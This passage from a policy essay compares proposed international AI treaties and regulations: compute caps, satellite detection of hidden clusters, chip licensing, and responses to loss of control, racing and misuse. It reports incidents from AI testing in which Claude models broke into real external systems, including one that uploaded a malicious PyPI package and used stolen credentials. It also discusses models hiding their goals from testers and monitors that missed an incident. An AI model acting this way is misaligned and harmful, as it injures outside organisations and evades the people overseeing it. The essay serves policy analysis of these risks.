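The limit could still help. Most universities and companies would probably declare their chips if the law required it, and a prosecutor could punish an owner who didn't without proving what the chips had computed. But a foreign government can't check the result from outside. The United States and China would each have to trust the other's police to look for small clusters. Koopmanschap and Barten leave open how two rivals would check each other's domestic enforcement, which may be the hardest part of the MIRI draft to verify.

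*A Narrow Path* bans clusters of about 10,000 H100s or more. This is close to the size that satellites can find, so other countries could largely check the ban for themselves. They couldn't check the licences this way, because licensing starts at about 100 H100s. Koopmanschap and Barten find that the plan includes satellite, aerial and power monitoring, but no whistleblower protection or other use of human sources to find hidden sites.

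No methods of detecting hidden sites are listed for Aguirre's plan or the Pause Button. Both plans instead use chips that stop working unless their licence is renewed. Such chips are of little use in a secret data centre of any size, so inspectors may not need to find it. Baker and colleagues also consider chips of this kind as a way to deal with undeclared clusters. Until secure chips have replaced most older ones, though, these plans would need a search much like the one in the MIRI draft.

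Plan A is less vulnerable to a missed site because it tolerates hidden projects that fall far behind. Proposals that regulate companies avoid most of the search for hidden sites by focusing on developers whose main suppliers are known.

### If the computation needed falls threefold a year

All these comparisons apply to current training methods. If those methods improve threefold each year, as the MIRI draft assumes, a cheat would need a smaller site each year.

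This restricts how long satellites can support a limit. Suppose a cheat is willing to spend one year on a secret training run. One H100 performs about 3.1 × 10^22 FLOP in that time, under the usual assumptions. After n years of better methods, the number of chips needed to match what now takes a run of R FLOP is

R ÷ (3^n × 3.1 × 10^22)

| Years from now | H100s needed to match a 10^27 FLOP run of today | H100s needed to match a 10^24 FLOP run of today |
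|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32,000 | 32 |
| 1 | 11,000 | 11 |
| 2 | 3,600 | 4 |
| 3 | 1,200 | 1 |
| 5 | 130 | Less than 1 |
| 7 | 15 | Less than 1 |

The number of chips a site needs to match today's run of 10^27 FLOP within a year would fall to 10,000 after about 13 months. Satellites would then be much less likely to reveal the site. After seven years, such a site would be small enough to fall outside the MIRI draft's declaration rule. Lowering the legal limit on training runs each year wouldn't make these sites easier to find.

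More efficient chips would make hidden sites even harder to detect. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that computing performance per watt improves about 1.6-fold a year. Together with better training methods, this improvement would cut the electricity needed for a given capability almost fivefold a year. A hidden site that now needs about 32 megawatts would need less than 7 a year later. This applies only if its operator can get the newest chips. Tracking new chip production therefore also helps governments find hidden sites, because it keeps those sites dependent on older, less efficient hardware.

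Restrictions on research could slow the decline as well. If they reduced the yearly improvement from threefold to 1.5-fold, the site in the table would take almost three years to shrink to 10,000 chips and nearly 19 years to shrink to 16. The 1.5 figure is only an illustration, because Koopmanschap and Barten leave the question of how much a research ban would achieve to future work.

Baker and colleagues doubt that any agreement could prevent violations indefinitely while computing becomes cheaper and more efficient. They suggest using verification to watch the most advanced models, so that governments can understand new capabilities and prepare defences before those capabilities spread. For this, inspectors can concentrate on the largest clusters, which are the easiest to find. This approach would be enough for dangers that people can learn to defend against, such as some cyberattacks.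 Drafters who fear a superintelligence that no defence could stop would still need to find small clusters or slow the research that makes those clusters dangerous.

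## Which risk each layer is meant to reduce

How much a small hidden cluster matters depends on what its owner might do with it. Scher and colleagues list many dangers from people using AI as a tool, including cyberattacks, new biological weapons, economic upheaval and police-state surveillance, but they think humanity could probably survive these. They wrote the MIRI draft mainly to prevent a scenario in which AI stops being a passive tool and permanently takes control away from people.

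Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote Plan A, ranks the dangers in a similar order. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he put loss of control first, followed by concentration of power, a third world war and mass unemployment. He put misuse by criminals and other weak actors last because he thinks society can mostly manage it, except perhaps for biological weapons. The two most detailed plans therefore give misuse a low priority in their rules.

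### Loss of control

The MIRI draft relies on limits on training runs and research to prevent loss of control, by keeping anyone from training a dangerous model. Its chip and facility rules let inspectors enforce those limits. The compute cap treaty of 2023 takes the same approach with much weaker inspection, and the Pause Button does so with controls inside the chips. Aguirre also uses a cap on computation to stop a runaway to superintelligence. He wants that prohibition to be international because a company can usually avoid a national ban by moving abroad.

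Other plans are meant to identify dangerous models and stop them. Under the Conditional AI Safety Treaty and Amodei's outline, outsiders test models and a government can halt the ones that fail. *A Narrow Path* places the check earlier, requiring a developer to have an approved plan for reducing risks before a large training run.

Kokotajlo doubts that testing will always reveal an AI system's flaws, because a capable system with the wrong goals might hide those goals until people could no longer correct it. Plan A's slowdown is meant to give researchers years to look for such hidden failures.

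### Races between states and spread to other countries

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) worry that AI could upset the balance of power and make a great-power war more likely. They rely mostly on the threat of sabotage, with some openness about data centres to keep the standoff calm. The MIRI draft and Plan A rely on inspections of chips and facilities, so that each government can slow down once it sees that the other has. Scher and colleagues describe the race as a collective action problem and cite Elon Musk, who has indicated that he takes part because he believes it would happen without him. MAGIC would leave only one laboratory in the race, while Trager and colleagues would use trade penalties to make cutting corners expensive.

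The export controls Amodei proposes would lengthen the American lead so that the United States could slow down without losing it, but they would not reassure China. Besides rules, Aguirre hopes that governments will come to believe AGI would absorb their power instead of adding to it, which would give them less reason to race to build it.

Nearly every international plan relies on chip controls to stop capability from spreading to non-parties. Article I of the MIRI draft would let only parties own AI chips, or the means of making them, that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. The stated purpose is safety, but because the United States and China would both have to approve each sale of chipmaking machines, either could also hold back another member's chip industry for commercial reasons.

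Plan A restricts who can buy chips, but it calls for dozens of companies around the world to catch up with the leaders. It treats the spread of capability among supervised companies as a way to reduce risk, whereas most of the other plans try to limit that spread.

### Misuse

Misuse is most prominent in *Superintelligence Strategy*, which warns that the spread of AI systems with the skills of hackers and virologists would make it easier for rogue actors to cause a catastrophe. Its rules on chips and weights are aimed at these actors. *A Narrow Path* and the Conditional AI Safety Treaty rely more on checking what a model can do before its public release.

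Scher and colleagues treat reduced misuse as a welcome side effect of the halt. It would stop new models from becoming more useful to criminals, but apart from research, the articles don't regulate what people do with models they may lawfully run. They consider building better defences instead, but conclude that this wouldn't be enough. Biological attacks, for example, might remain cheap while defending against them remained infeasible. Even in cybersecurity, defenders may eventually be able to protect every critical system, but attackers could get capable AI before that work was finished. This is a good argument for stopping before such models exist, but it doesn't address how to prevent their misuse afterwards.

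### Concentration of power

Plan A treats concentration of power as a danger nearly equal to extinction. The AI Futures Project expects that if a company managed to align its systems, a tiny group or a single person would control the world's only superintelligences for some months. Some of their options would amount to taking over the world. To prevent this, Plan A requires developers to publish their research, which lets competitors catch up and shows what values a company is putting into its models. Slower progress also helps, because a small lead is less likely to become an overwhelming one.

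The MIRI draft would ban the training that could produce a superintelligence, so that nobody could use one to seize power. MAGIC and *A Narrow Path* would take the power of advanced AI away from companies and individual governments, but would give much of it to one international institution.

### Four test cases

The table shows which rules would apply in four situations. "None" means the proposal has no rule aimed at that situation, even if another rule might help indirectly.

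| Proposal | A party withdraws and races | Criminals run openly released weights | Better methods make a permitted run dangerous | A model attacks outsiders during testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute cap treaty | Six months' notice | Ban on possession above 10^24 FLOP | Yearly review; ban on human-level AI at any size | Report danger; emergency plans |
| *A Narrow Path* | International institutions, in a later phase | Application licence, for licensed models | Bans that apply at any size | Ban on AI that can escape its environment |
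| Aguirre | Foreign governors withhold permission, if they share control | Developer's liability | Approval by capability | Liability |
| *Superintelligence Strategy* | Threat of sabotage | None | Threat of sabotage, if rivals notice | None |
| Pause Button | Treaty body stops renewing licences | Licences, on chips that have them | Panel lowers the ceiling | None |
| MIRI draft | Surrender of chips; force | None | Research ban; lower thresholds | None |
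| Plan A | Destruction of chips built since the deal | None for models already released | Shared ceiling on capability | Public record of outgoing data |
| Amodei's outline | None | None for models already released | Capability thresholds | Incident disclosure; resident evaluators |

### When a party withdraws and races

Suppose a country with 100,000 declared H100s abandons the MIRI agreement without notice and starts a large training run. Another party can demand an explanation under Article XI. The country has 36 hours to acknowledge the demand and five days to answer it. With 8-bit arithmetic and 50 percent utilisation, its chips could by then perform

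100,000 chips × 5 days × 8.5 × 10^19 FLOP ≈ 4 × 10^25 FLOP

This is about 40 times the limit. The drafters kept the deadlines short, hoping other parties would wait for a ruling before using force, but waiting would be dangerous in this case.

The outcome would depend on whether the other parties could disable the chips. Scher and colleagues want chips consolidated partly because a few known sites are easier to watch and shut down, and a government that expects a shutdown has less reason to try. Their draft also allows for chips that the Executive Council can switch off remotely. But the Council acts by consensus, so the United States or China could presumably block a shutdown of its own chips. If all AI chips and the industry that makes them were dismantled, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild, but the drafters decided against this.

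Renewable chip licences are a strong safeguard against a country leaving the treaty if someone outside that country controls the renewals. If the country's own regulator issues the licences, it can keep renewing them after the country withdraws. Al Ramiah and colleagues allow for either arrangement. Amodei's proposed law has the same weakness as domestic licensing, because a government that wants to race can repeal its own rules.

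The plans also differ on where to put the data centres that could be targets. *Superintelligence Strategy* would put them far from cities, and Plan A would put some abroad. The MIRI draft would leave them where they are because its drafters think other countries could probably shut them down without much harm to people nearby.

### When criminals run a model they have downloaded

The MIRI cluster limit makes illegal training slow, but it does little to stop people from running a very large model. A criminal group with 16 H100 chips could run a downloaded model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, because the model takes up 1,000 gigabytes and the chips have 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total. The group could also retrain the model for about a week, perhaps to remove its safeguards, before the training run reached the size at which the draft requires approval.

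Scher and colleagues write that their framework focuses on preventing training and that "controls on inference would require more invasive measures". Inspectors can approve or refuse a training run once, but judging how people use a finished model requires examining what they ask it to do. AI companies already look for users who want help with biological weapons, but Scher and colleagues don't know how thorough this monitoring is or whether it would stay reliable with more capable models.

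A company can act against customers of its own service. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in areas including cyberattacks, scams and biology. But nobody has that kind of control over a group that runs a model's weights on its own chips.

Aguirre's chips could in principle meter inference as well as training, but in his worked example only clusters of about 1,000 H100s or more need regular permission. The Pause Button's licences could apply to a single chip, but the regulator would have to know which owners were criminals.

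The compute cap treaty has the clearest rule, because it prohibits possession of any model trained with more than 10^24 FLOP. Criminals would ignore the ban, but police could arrest them for having such a model before they used it, and reputable websites would presumably stop distributing the weights. The ban would also prevent law-abiding people from using these models.

Developer obligations have to take effect before a model is released, because neither a government nor the developer could recall copies people already had. Under Amodei's outline, a government could block a dangerous new model, and under Aguirre's plan, its developer might decide not to release it because the legal risk was too great.

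### When better methods make a permitted run dangerous

Scher and colleagues think much better training methods are probably possible, because current AI needs far more data to learn than a person does. Someone might find a method that makes a run of 5 × 10^21 FLOP dangerous. That run would be half the size at which the MIRI draft requires approval, so the developer could use a technique that isn't on the permitted list without an inspector seeing it. The research ban would cover the discovery, and the Technical Body could lower the threshold once it knew about the method, but its tests of declared runs might never reveal the method.

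A model can also improve without further training, so the Technical Body is supposed to watch for new prompting methods that make an old model perform much better. Scher and colleagues say in their notes that the research ban has to include better inference algorithms, but the four kinds of restricted research listed in Article VIII concern training methods and chips. The article's general wording might cover a new prompting method, but listing such methods would be safer.

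Rules based on capability fit this case better. Aguirre's tiers and the behavioural bans in *A Narrow Path* apply to a dangerous model however little computation was used to train it, provided its developer recognises the danger and reports it. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty would not cover the model, because its audits start only above a computation threshold. Amodei's capability thresholds might not cover it either if the developer was a small company that nobody considered close to the frontier.

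Some plans could make the problem worse. If a rule delays training but not research, developers could build up a backlog of better methods, which Lifland calls a "software overhang", and use them all in one permitted run. Under Plan A, a dangerous method might become public before anyone recognised the danger.

### When a model attacks outsiders during testing

In September 2026, Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which covers four occasions when its Claude models broke into other organisations' systems. In each case, the company was testing whether a model could retrieve secret information from a target computer in a fictional scenario. The instructions said there was no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. The models ran without their usual safeguards against cyberattacks, which is standard for such tests.

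In the most worrying incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target. An unreleased research model stopped after writing in its reasoning that the systems were real, but it continued the attack in most reruns.

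Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported three of the incidents in July. The company then considered them closer to operational failures, because the models' written reasoning regularly described the internet as a simulation. It changed its view after later experiments, in which researchers edited the Mythos 5 record to make a simulation less plausible. The model still attacked, and stopped only when the evidence against a simulation was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the incidents to biased reasoning and recklessness as well as the open internet connection. It found no sign that the models had goals beyond the exercise or tried to hide what they did.

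The MIRI draft has no rule for a test like this, which is neither a training run nor restricted research. Anthropic presumably trained these models with far more than 10^24 FLOP, so an earlier agreement would have stopped it from building them. An agreement that began now would let people keep using them. *A Narrow Path* bans AI that can escape its designated environment, though a model might not count as having escaped if someone left the connection open. Aguirre's liability rules would give the victims a claim for damages.

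Amodei's outline is the closest match because it covers internal use, requires companies to disclose serious incidents and places evaluators inside the companies. Anthropic has already given METR access to its records and staff for an independent investigation, initially for eight weeks.

However, a company can disclose only what it notices. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 test records, missed one of the incidents, which took place in January. The company found it in August, then searched 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. Its tests before release hadn't shown misalignment this severe. Even a new monitor that reads a model's reasoning missed the Mythos 5 incident, because it relied on the model's account that the systems were simulated.

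New monitors that block actions as they happen reliably catch this behaviour. In a simulated version of the test, two newer models took severely harmful actions about 30 percent of the time, compared with about 80 percent for Mythos 5. Developer obligations could encourage such improvements, but the tests behind those obligations can't yet show that a model is safe.

A facility rule might have done more, since Anthropic believes the incidents wouldn't have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended. MAGIC's laboratory would have no internet connection, and Plan A's research sites would limit the speed of outgoing data and keep a public record of it. A malicious package is probably small enough to get out despite the speed limit, but the record would at least show that it had left.

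Isolation wouldn't suit every test. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions after testers deliberately gave it internet access.

### Existing models and people who ignore the rules

Limits on new training do little about the downloaded model or the Claude incidents, because those models already exist. The texts mostly support this, but several plans add other rules for existing models. Aguirre's cap on computation applies to running a model as well as training it, and Plan A's inference data centres could run only approved models. These rules work best on large operators, and a group with 16 chips could avoid most of them.

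Developer obligations suit a company like Anthropic, which investigates its own accidents and invites outsiders in, but they do little about a criminal group or a government that has decided to race. To stop a developer that refuses to cooperate, an authority needs power over something the developer can't do without. *A Narrow Path* proposes getting this power through licensed cloud companies that check customers and can shut down their work, though a developer with its own hidden chips would escape this control too.

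### Where one aim costs another

Consolidating chips makes it easier to stop a country from racing, but whoever controls the sites where the chips are held can also cut off a company, a university or a political opponent. Scher and colleagues reply that superintelligence is the greater danger to liberty, and that the halt would give governments time to set up institutions to control it. Neither argument covers a government that uses its control over the sites to decide who may run ordinary AI.

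Ajeya Cotra, who writes the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, argues that if AI companies published their research, outsiders could look for dangers they hadn't thought to ask about. She ran METR's study of the risks at leading AI companies, in which METR had to show that each question was clearly connected to those risks. For months, only a small group at METR could discuss the answers while the companies decided what to remove.

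A hidden project would learn from the same publications how to build better models. Anthropic's release of the full Mythos 5 transcript is a small example, since it lets outsiders check the company's analysis but also records the steps of a successful attack. Plan A replies that the weights would stay secret, even from the companies' own researchers, and that a hidden project would still lack chips. Cotra supports full openness but doubts that governments will get it, because companies would lose extremely valuable secrets and the United States would lose much of its lead over China. She expects a more limited system based on outside auditors. This would reveal less to hidden projects, but the public would have to trust the auditors to ask the right questions.

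Plan A would spread capability to many companies, and each of them could have an accident like Anthropic's. The planners accept this risk because they consider a monopoly worse, and they expect the slower pace and open research to make accidents less likely. Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15 percent even if governments adopted the plan, but he supports it because he thinks every alternative is worse.
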